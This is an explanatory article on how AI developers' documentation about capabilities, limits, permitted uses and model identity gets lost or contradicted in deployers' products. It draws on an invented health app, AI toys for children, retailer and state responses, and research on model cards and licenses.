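# Keeping AI product claims consistent with what the model's developer says

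## Who tells whom what about an AI model?

A large AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini is a trained program that takes in text or images and generates text or images in response. Most people use it through a product such as a tutoring site, a customer-service chat or a health app. The developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer, often a different company, builds the model into a product and offers it to users. The end user is the person who uses the product, who normally has no contract with the developer and may not know its name.

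Developers publish information about their models, including test scores, known faults and forbidden uses. Deployers make their own claims in advertisements, terms of service and the small print under a chat box. The two accounts can conflict. A developer may warn that its model invents facts while a deployer advertises expert answers, or the developer may forbid a use that the deployer sells. The user will usually see only the deployer's version. Keeping the accounts consistent involves contracts, engineering and law, all of which depend on who writes what, and for whom.

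### The chain from developer to user

Quillwort is an invented phone app that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The small company behind it has not trained any models. It pays a cloud host for access to GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, through an API (a connection that lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get a reply). Before the user's first message, Quillwort sends the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually cannot see. This prompt names the model Dr Quill and tells it to sound confident. Quillwort's conduct is also invented, but the OpenAI documents are real.

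The cloud host is an intermediary, a term that also covers resellers and routing services. In the simplest arrangement, OpenAI has a contract with the host, the host has one with Quillwort, and Quillwort has one with the user. Real chains are often more complicated. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization supplies the language model, a second trains it further, and two hospitals provide the data. The paper treats such chains as directed graphs, with an arrow from each component to anything built from it. A company typically knows the components one step above its own, sometimes two, but generally not the whole graph, and Quillwort's user can see only as far as Quillwort.

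Intermediaries pass on documents as well as access, and their copies can become outdated. Databricks, a data and AI platform, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, printed in October 2025, in its customer documentation. The copy has a one-line rule on medical and legal advice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, also forbids implying that the AI holds professional credentials. A deployer who relied on the stored copy would not learn from it that calling an AI "Dr Quill" is a problem.

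The word "deployer" means different things in American and EU law. In American law, and in industry usage, it means roughly a company that puts an AI product in front of people. The law firm Baker Donelson uses it this way in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, when it describes a California statute that stops AI "developers and deployers" from falsely suggesting a medical license. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. Quillwort sells a system under its own name, so in EU terms it is a "provider", and because it builds a model into that system it is also a "downstream provider". A clinic that used Quillwort with its patients would be a deployer under the Act, but a patient typing at home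 would not. OpenAI would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a model that performs many tasks and can go into many products.

"Developer" is nearly as ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic often use the word in their policies to mean their customers, in this case Quillwort's programmers.

### The documents and their readers

The developer's best-known document is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test results and caveats. The idea for the out-of-scope entry came partly from warning labels on food and toys. The card's intended readers include people affected by the model, who might use it to pursue remedies.

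Model cards have since grown, but their readership seems to have stayed narrow. Developers now publish system cards for their most capable models, which are longer and also cover safety tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of one such card from Anthropic, puts the card's length at more than 200 pages. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) observe in *Model Cards Revisited* that the people who use model cards are often developers checking whether their own systems will comply with laws and standards. Brooks, Huang and Mace judge in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* that the contents "may be largely inscrutable" to everyone else.

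A usage policy contains the developer's rules on what people may do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including programmers, cloud customers and the end users of other companies' products. Someone using an app built on Claude therefore falls under a policy they may have no reason to look for. In practice, the most important reader is the deployer, because Anthropic can suspend its access.

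The API terms are the actual contract, and they settle who bears which losses. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, the company agrees to indemnify API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions that depend on what the customer or its end users knew or should have known. That promise covers Quillwort but not its users. API terms can also restrict how the model is used. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to provide medical advice.

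Developers also publish technical documentation, which a deployer's programmers consult while they build. On its *Responsible AI* page, Google Cloud lists overconfidence, poor handling of rare cases and hallucination (output that is false or invented but presented as fact) as limitations. It also reminds customers that they remain responsible for following Google's policies.

Quillwort's own documents are shorter. The store page advertises the app to people who have not yet installed it, and the terms of service are a contract with its users. The on-screen notices, perhaps a line under the text box or a label at the top of the chat, are the only information about the model that users see while asking a question. The store page may carry more legal weight than the marketing staff expect, because under the EU AI Act a system's "intended purpose" depends on the provider's promotional and sales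 materials as well as its instructions for use and technical documentation.

### Four kinds of statement

In these documents, companies make four kinds of statement that can conflict: what the model can do, where it fails, what people may use it for, and which model is running. For Quillwort, the developer's statements come from the usage policies and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The health scores in that card come from HealthBench, a public test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

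| Kind of statement | OpenAI's documents | Quillwort's store page and chat window (invented) | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench; 36.6 on HealthBench Hard | Store page: "As reliable as your own doctor" | Overstated ability |
| Where it fails | Fewer factual errors than the previous model, in conversations chosen because earlier models had erred | Chat window: no mention of errors | Omitted limit |
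| What people may use it for | No tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved; no implied credentials | Chat window: "Ask Dr Quill to adjust your dose" | Prohibited use |
| Which model is running | Separate scores for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Luna | Store page: "Powered by GPT-6 Astra", though most questions go to GPT-5.6 Luna | Wrong model named |

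The claim about ability is the easiest to check, although the score needs interpretation. A result of 58.3 is a share of the available points, not the percentage of answers that were right, and it is adjusted for length because long answers have more chances to collect points. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, and revised Astra's health scores on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration in the tests. A store page that quoted the first version would have been out of date in under three weeks. Still, no reading of the score supports "as reliable as your own doctor".

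Quillwort has published nothing about the model's failures, and this sort of conflict is harder to spot than a false claim. It can't simply copy an error rate from OpenAI into a notice, because OpenAI warns that it tests on especially error-prone conversations and that the rates should be far higher than in ordinary use. Quillwort could at least write that the model sometimes presents false information as fact. Some developers say little more than that themselves. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, for example, lists hallucinations as a general limitation of such models and refers readers to the previous model's card for further limits.

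Rewording the store page would not resolve the conflict over use, because the conflict comes from what the app does. Quillwort would have to involve a licensed professional or keep to general information, and drop the "Dr" either way. The remedy also depends on whose model it uses. Anthropic would want a qualified person to review any change of dose before the user received it, but its extra requirements do not cover general health information or wellness content. Google's API terms rule out medical advice altogether.

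So the user needs to know which model is running to look up anything else. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has 28 entries under the Gemini heading alone, most of which cover one version each. Quillwort's substitution also makes a measurable difference, though how much depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Luna scores lower than GPT-6 Astra by 2.5 points on HealthBench, 4.6 on HealthBench Hard and 9.0 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional the most informative of the three for new models, but it tests clinicians' uses, which differ somewhat from Quillwort's.

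A deployer can also leave out the model's name. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure need not identify Anthropic, Claude or the model. An app that omits the name makes no false statement about its model, but its users have no way to find the right model card.

### Limits, prohibitions and disclaimers

Suppose Quillwort's lawyers notice some of this and add a line to the terms of service: "For information only. Not medical advice. We accept no liability for errors." At most, this line settles who pays for errors. It doesn't address the developer's warnings, though the company may feel that it does.

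A limit is a factual claim about the model, such as that it sometimes invents drug interactions, and it gives the user a reason to check an answer. A prohibition is a rule, typically enforced by cutting off access, and it implies nothing about the model's competence. OpenAI reports rising health scores for its models but still forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a license without appropriate involvement from a professional. A reader would be wrong to infer from the ban that the model is bad at medicine, or from the scores that such tools are allowed.

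Bloomberg Government's article *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes developers' terms on professional advice as a way of shifting liability to users. The article calls the OpenAI clause it discusses a disclaimer, though the clause is worded as a prohibition. Both descriptions seem fair, since a clause can forbid a use and also help the developer defend itself if someone ignores it.

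The difference matters most when someone is using the app. A user might ask Dr Quill whether to take two tablets after missing one, and get the wrong answer. If a visible notice had said that the model makes mistakes about doses, the user might have gone to a pharmacist. Enforcing the prohibition would have stopped the app from answering. The disclaimer has no effect until the user complains. It also doesn't bring the app within OpenAI's rules, because advice about one person's dose is tailored advice whatever Quillwort calls it.

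Some notices combine these functions. In a notice archived by ConductAtlas, Google warns users of its Gemini apps that the apps may provide inaccurate information, asks them to verify it, and tells them not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Only the warning about inaccuracy describes the model. A deployer who shortened the notice to its last instruction would keep the legal protection but no longer tell users that the information may be inaccurate.

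### When developer and deployer are the same company

The division of labor between companies does not cause all of these conflicts. OpenAI both develops GPT and deploys ChatGPT, and the EU's definition of a downstream provider expressly includes firms that integrate their own models. OpenAI is in a better position than Quillwort because the people who write its advertising can ask the people who ran the tests, but it still describes its models quite differently to different readers.

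In a June 2026 product announcement, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. It asked physicians to write answers to representative questions, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the human ones, in a study covering 3,500 reviewed responses. The company also reported that the share of health answers with a flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months. None of this contradicts the later system card, with its length penalties and corrected scores, but someone who read only the announcement would get a more favorable impression. The 71% is a relative fall, so readers can't work out from it how many answers still contain an error. Quillwort's marketing staff might also be tempted to borrow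 the comparison with physicians, but that study tested a different model, and it didn't test an app that tells its model to sound confident.

Even within one company, it can be unclear which model is in use. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus. A product name can also refer to more than a model. According to the review of Anthropic's card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, those two products use the same model, but Fable adds classifiers, a type of automatic filter.

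## How did models not meant for children end up in toys?

Real products share all of Quillwort's faults. In 2025 and 2026 shoppers could buy teddy bears, rabbits and robots that talk with small children, and some sellers said their toys ran on models from OpenAI or Google. Such a toy has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. It sends the child's words to a language model on a remote server and speaks the reply. The toymaker is the deployer and the child is the end user, but a parent buys the toy, usually relying only on the box or an online listing. Retailers such as Amazon are also part of the chain, and they proved to have more power over sales than the developers did.

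### Age rules for chatbots and for toys

Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and that Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. These limits apply to people who use the developer's own product. A four-year-old with a talking bear has no account with any developer, so the relevant rules are those that developers set for companies building on their models.

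Google's current terms for the Gemini API, in effect since March 23, 2026, prohibit customers from using it in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. Because of the word "likely", the ban would cover a plush rabbit even if the seller describes it as a gift for adults. The February 2024 version of the terms already had this clause. The terms do not govern direct use of Google Cloud's services, so a toymaker that reached Gemini through Google Cloud would be under a different contract.

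OpenAI lets companies build products for children. It has said that toymakers must "keep minors safe" and ensure that children do not encounter sexual, violent or self-harm content. Its policies also forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18. A toy for a four-year-old can therefore comply with OpenAI's rules, even though the same child is not allowed to use ChatGPT.

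R.J. Cross, who leads research on AI toys at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, told Landymore that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe version of their own chatbot to let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. One reasonable reply is that a toymaker can restrict the topics, add filters and give parents controls, while a general-purpose chatbot may have none of these. But this reply only holds if the toymaker does so, and a developer that knows nothing about the toy would have difficulty finding out.

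### The sign-up test

In a test published on March 2, 2026, PIRG's researchers applied for developer access at five companies to see how much each would ask them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than contact and payment details. Anthropic was the only one to ask what the testers would do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built chatbots that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

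Park (2026), PIRG's president, later accused AI companies of outsourcing child safety to third parties that the public knows nothing about. The test supports that charge, but only for the first step. It can't show what would have happened after launch, because the simulated bear never talked with large numbers of children. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against violators, and that it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors. A researcher's few minutes with a prototype are a weak test of those classifiers.

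Anthropic's question also has limits, since an applicant can lie. But it would at least produce a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children, which is the record Cross would want in a developer's place. A developer could use it to test those products first.

The researchers also looked at toys already on sale and found at least five that sellers said used Gemini, despite Google's ban. The count for OpenAI is less certain. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports more than 20 toys, but treats the sellers' claims as fact. Some of these claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy, and outsiders could not confirm them all. Toymakers that do use Gemini have probably broken Google's terms, unless they got access under another contract, while any that falsely claim to use it have misled parents about what is inside.

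Parents had little chance of finding this out. In a letter to toy companies, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and its co-signers complained that the industry was not open enough about which models it used, how it tested its products and what safeguards it had added. At the same time, Cross told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that a toy may send a family's conversations to the toymaker, probably to the AI company behind it, and possibly to other companies.

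### What testers heard from the toys

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first of PIRG's yearly surveys of toy hazards to include AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the researchers how to light a match and where to find knives and pills, and it discussed sexual fetishes at length when they prompted it. PIRG published a second report in December. Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, described the problem as partly one of toymakers misusing AI companies' models.

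For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media examined three popular toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, in January and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The rating covered privacy, child development and emotional attachment as well as bad answers, so a toy with perfect filters might still have received it. Common Sense Media (2026) advised parents to avoid AI toys for children aged 5 and under, and to use extreme caution for those aged 6 to 12.

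PIRG ran another test in November 2026, on seven toys. Two did badly, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave advice on "safe words" and soft floggers, and told researchers where to find bleach, batteries and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A child may well talk to a toy for an hour, and a toymaker that checks its product with a few single questions could easily miss the decline.

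The most informative results come from toys that PIRG had tested before. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Miko 3 was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could now turn its chatbot off entirely. Alilo's bunny failed for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests. So a toymaker can make such a toy considerably safer, as OpenAI's rules assume, but a promise to do so is not good evidence that it has. Researchers steered all of these conversations, so the results don't show how often a child would hear inappropriate content in ordinary play.

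Some of the failures did not involve sex or knives. Ropet advertises a Minor Mode that is supposed to stop its robotic pet from taking new photos, but the pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher with the mode on. NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys in the same month. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that the Contixo Pixie-Paw recounted historical atrocities in graphic detail when asked, the Smile Leizi companion kept switching from English to Mandarin, and Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, sold as an educational tool, misspelled "apple" and "playground". The maker overstated the rabbit's ability, and a developer's rules on child safety would not have caught that.

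### OpenAI suspends FoloToy

OpenAI responded to the Kumma findings within the month by suspending FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy itself decided to stop selling its AI toys, including the bears, for a time. OpenAI's suspension only took away one supplier of models, and a toymaker can look for another.

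The suspension did not affect other companies' bears. About a week later, Landymore reported in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* that Amazon was selling others whose sellers also named OpenAI's models.

By March 2026 FoloToy was claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a newer model than the one it had lost access to. OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore considers three explanations. FoloToy might have been lying about the model. It might have opened an account under another name, which the sign-up test suggests would be easy. Or it might have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without OpenAI's servers. In that case the bear would be using an OpenAI model other than GPT-5.1, and OpenAI would have no access to cut off. OpenAI declined to clarify.

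So the ban was still in place, by OpenAI's account, when Kumma went back on sale. The toy came back with better filters. The suspension may have encouraged FoloToy to build them, but so may the publicity, and it's hard to separate the two.

### Letters to toymakers and regulators

Politicians first approached the toymakers. In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mattel, Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Little Learners Toys and Keyi Robot to ask about their data-sharing policies and their safeguards against sexual and violent content, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators demand answers on AI toys from leading manufacturers*. Fairplay and about 100 other organizations and experts then urged the six companies to publish their answers. In March 2026, a group of senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. In the letter, published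 on the website of the U.S. Senate (2026), they ask for marketing that makes clear that these toys cannot replace human teaching and interaction. They also repeat PIRG's finding that toys misrepresented their data practices.

None of these letters required anyone to withdraw a toy, but public pressure has worked at an earlier stage. Mattel postponed its plans for AI toys after an outcry from child-safety advocates, according to The National (2025). A little-known brand on a marketplace may not have the same reasons to wait as a large company with a reputation to protect.

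The companies tended to hold one another responsible. OpenAI said that protecting minors was the toymaker's job. Google's terms make customers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and mention possible review only for apps with looser settings. When campaigners complained to Amazon in November 2026, it first replied that third-party sellers must comply with the law. Each position is defensible by itself, but together they meant that no company in the supply chain had clearly committed to testing the Alilo bunny in an hour-long conversation before a three-year-old used it.

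### Retailers remove the toys

A coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts sent a letter of complaint to Amazon and eBay on November 23, 2026. It had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18 on the same page. Daily Voice reported that the letter's examples included a plush bunny for three-year-olds that could link to ChatGPT, which OpenAI bars children under 13 from using. Anyone who compared OpenAI's rule with the seller's claim could have seen the conflict, but it seems that nobody with the power to remove the listing had compared them.

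Amazon changed its policy nine days later. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) dates the change to Wednesday, December 2, and mentions similar moves by Walmart and Macy's about two weeks earlier. Brands now need Amazon's approval before listing an AI toy, as sellers of life jackets and car tires already did. According to TechSpot, an approved toy must comply with privacy and design laws, have content filters and parental controls, and let parents review and delete their child's data. Amazon removed most AI toys from its site at the same time.

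This measure took more toys off sale than any other had. Giella, citing Fairplay, lists eight affected brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Ropet, Contixo and Fitkol. The Pixie-Paw also disappeared from the online stores of Walmart, Target and Macy's. Smile said it had voluntarily withdrawn some toys because of inconsistent responses and language switching. Contixo and Fitkol did not answer requests for comment.

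Amazon's removals went beyond the toys that had failed tests. Miko, which was also on Fairplay's list, objected to the general suspicion. The company told Giella that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on its own child-safety benchmarks, that it holds a children's privacy certification, and that PIRG had found its safeguards the most consistent. The benchmark result is the company's own. PIRG's researchers reported improvements in Miko 3, but Common Sense Media had included the same toy in its "Unacceptable" rating ten months earlier.

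It is too early to say how well the approval process will work. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that a few toys had slipped through and asked Amazon to make the process transparent. AI companions for adults are still on sale, so sellers who were already labeling toddlers' toys "16 to 18" could easily relabel them for adults. The published conditions do not require sellers to name the model or prove that its developer allows the use. A toymaker could presumably meet all of them with a Gemini model that Google's API terms forbid it to use. eBay, which received the same letter, had not followed Amazon's example by December 3.

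### The New York and California bans

Two states have gone further and temporarily banned the sale of such toys, whichever model they use. Neither law takes effect in time for the 2026 holiday season.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Ends | January 1, 2031 | Five years after it takes effect |
| Toys covered | For children under 16, with a companion chatbot | For children 12 and younger, with an AI companion |
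| Who enforces it | People who sue | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

California's law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir emotion. A toy that answers spelling questions and remembers nothing might therefore stay legal.

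CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill covered toys "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children, while the final version covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children's play. Under the final wording, a seller who advertises a toy rabbit for three-year-olds can't easily avoid being covered by setting the listing's age field to 16. Lawmakers also lowered the age limit from 18 to 16. The remedies include damages, court orders and attorney's fees, according to a California Assembly analysis.

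New York's ban on AI chatbot toys covers making, distributing, selling and holding them for sale. The enforcement clause in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is narrower. It lets the attorney general sue an "operator", meaning whoever operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. That plainly includes a toymaker that runs the chatbot, but the text is less clear about a shop that only sells the toy or a developer that supplies the model. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) notes that the governor's office cited a consumer watchdog's toy tests to support the law.

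These laws avoid the problem that kept the developers' rules from working. Google can enforce its ban only if it discovers that a toy uses Gemini, and OpenAI could not stop FoloToy from advertising GPT-5.1. A court applying the state bans has to determine what the toy does and who it is for, and it can examine the toy and its advertising.

A drawback of the bans is that they don't distinguish good toys from bad ones. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the measure is too broad and would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Kumma's improvement gives that objection some weight, since a bear that now ends inappropriate conversations falls under the same ban as a rabbit that doesn't, if both count as companions. If the danger lies in what the toys say, testing and approval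 would be a more proportionate response. But Common Sense Media and Fairplay also worry about children becoming attached to the toys, and about toys taking the place of people. Better filters and more accurate labels would not address those concerns.

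## Why do a model's limits get lost on the way to the user?

Google and OpenAI had written down their rules on children before the talking toys went on sale, but a deployer who wants to tell users about a model's weaknesses may find that the developer never published them. Information about limits also gets lost when someone copies or modifies a model, and it can become inaccurate once a deployer has built something new around the model. Some deployers leave it out because the product sells better without it. Better documents would help with several of these problems, but not with a company that prefers not to disclose a model's limits.

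### Limits that nobody wrote down

The main source of open-weight models is Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The text on each model's page serves as its model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. They also searched the cards for words linked to a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency.

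| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit license | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

So a deployer nearly always has something to read, though it may not help. The search found terms about information security in 288 cards and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, but a keyword count can't distinguish a test result from a passing remark. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that caused them. Quillwort, the invented health app, couldn't write a useful notice from such a disclaimer. It would need to know, for example, that the model starts inventing drug interactions in long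 conversations.

Demand from deployers does not seem to have improved model cards so far. The most popular models have the most customers asking questions, but the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety terms, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models fewer.

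The figure for usage policies is low partly because it excludes Alibaba's published policy for Qwen. The researchers did not count that policy because neither the model cards nor the license terms mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would roughly double the share. But a deployer who works from the card would probably miss a policy that the card doesn't link to.

The largest developers publish more, but selectively. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information disclosed. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21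 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, and 12 published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare for the most advanced models. A deployer can therefore expect to learn what a commercial model is good at and which uses are prohibited, but may struggle to find out how it fails.

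Even a carefully written model card may leave out what a deployer most needs. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. They drew five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised, and five from models then trending on Hugging Face. Four of the praised cards included a risk assessment, but only two of the trending ones did. Few cards described the factors that affect accuracy, although the original model-card proposal had a section for them. For Quillwort, these might include the language of the question or how rare the medicine is.

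### Terms that disappear when a model is reused

An open-weight model's license often includes prohibitions on how the model can be used. Meta's Llama license, for example, incorporates a usage policy. These licenses commonly require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms. This is a flow-down clause, which obliges a customer to impose the same duty on its own customers or users.

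Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked whether programmers do this. They collected records of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets, then traced 9,112 popular models to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By analyzing the code, they confirmed that 136,375 projects loaded at least one of these models rather than only mentioning it in a comment. They then compared each project's license with the model's.

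The licenses conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model's license restricted how the model could be used, but the project had a permissive license, such as MIT, that allows almost anything. Only 0.4% of projects built on models with such AI-specific licenses had a license of the same type.

The headline rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues also applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which gave 3.2%, and one from an earlier study, which gave 1.1%. They consider both tables inadequate because the tables were designed for ordinary software and overlook restrictions on how people use a model. That seems right, but their own figure may overstate how often licenses are broken. A project may contain only code that downloads the model, and a programmer who chooses the MIT license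 may mean it to cover only that code. A careful reader could still find the restrictions by following the model's name back to Hugging Face, but someone who read only the project's license would conclude that there were none.

Permissive licenses also typically require anyone passing on the work to include the license text and copyright notice. A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Among models labeled with one of three common permissive licenses, 95.8% lacked the full license text, so most deployers had no complete license to pass on. Where a model did have the required text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice.

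Unfamiliarity with licensing can't be the whole explanation, because 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications had complete paperwork for their own code. Their programmers seem to know how licenses work but not to apply that knowledge to models. Neither study looked at warnings or test results. Still, if a short notice backed by copyright law is rarely passed on, a voluntary warning probably fares no better.

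Reuse can also hide where a model came from. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. Chae and colleagues describe a similar gap for models trained on the output of other models. If a model refuses certain questions, a deployer may be unable to tell whether its developer chose that behavior or it came from someone else's system. If the original model had a well-documented weakness, the deployer would not know which model card to check.

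### When the product no longer matches the model

Even if OpenAI's account of the model's limits reaches Quillwort intact, it describes the model that OpenAI tested, and Quillwort sells something different. The app might use retrieval, in which a program searches a medical database and adds relevant passages to the user's question. This could prevent some invented answers, but it could also introduce mistakes from an outdated page. Quillwort might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on Quillwort's own examples. The app's hidden system prompt already tells the model to sound confident. Any of these changes could make the app more or less reliable than the model card suggests.

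Hopkins and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning preserves a property the developer built into a model. Their example was fairness, meaning that a model's predictions should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex once certain other facts are known. They found that a fine-tuned model may not keep the property. A deployer could undo it, though with some loss on other aims, and the original developer's choice still limited the combinations of fairness and performance the deployer could reach. The researchers think other design choices behave similarly, but they tested only fairness. At the least, a developer's statement that its model passed a test should not appear on the product page of a fine-tuned version without a new test.

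The model can also change after the deployer has finished testing. An update may break a product, and the deployer may be able to restore the old behavior only by finding another supplier. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a log of changes, but several, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI, do not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues say this may make it hard for customers to be sure they are using the right version. A host or deployer that swaps models without saying so creates the same problem for the user.

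### Why explanations get worse along the chain

Hopkins and colleagues also proved a result about more technical information. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant and the employer has to explain why. Software from one company reads the scanned application, software from a second extracts the text, and software from a third predicts the candidate's quality. The hiring tool then turns that prediction into a recommendation.

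An explanation here is a set of numbers that estimate how much a small change in each fact about the applicant would alter the result. A company with access to the whole system could measure this by slightly changing the application many times and fitting a straight-line approximation to the results. In the chain, each company can measure only its own tool, so it has to combine its measurements with its supplier's explanation.

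For a single fact, this amounts to multiplication. Suppose an extra year of experience raises the quality score by 3 points, and each quality point raises the hiring score by 2. An extra year then raises the hiring score by 6. But both numbers are estimates. If the companies measure them as 3.3 and 2.2, the combined figure is 7.26, so two 10% errors produce a 21% error. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the errors may not be in opposite directions.

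The theorem concerns a single line of d companies. Let e(d) be the expected squared error of the explanation from the company furthest from the user, and e(1) that of the final explanation. Under the paper's assumptions,

e(1) ≤ C^(d−1) × e(d) + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

where C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the tools respond to their inputs and how noisy the measurements are. If C is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With C equal to 2, for instance, a chain of four companies could multiply the initial squared error by eight, before adding the errors made along the way. This is an upper limit, so many chains will do better, but the authors show that it is tight, meaning that no lower limit would hold in general. The proof assumes that the measurement errors average out to zero and that each is independent of what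 happened earlier in the chain.

The authors then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, using 100 cases in each of 50 trials. The combined explanations differed more from the direct ones as chains became longer and as each tool drew on more suppliers. They were also misleading, since someone who followed a combined explanation would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision than the direct one required.

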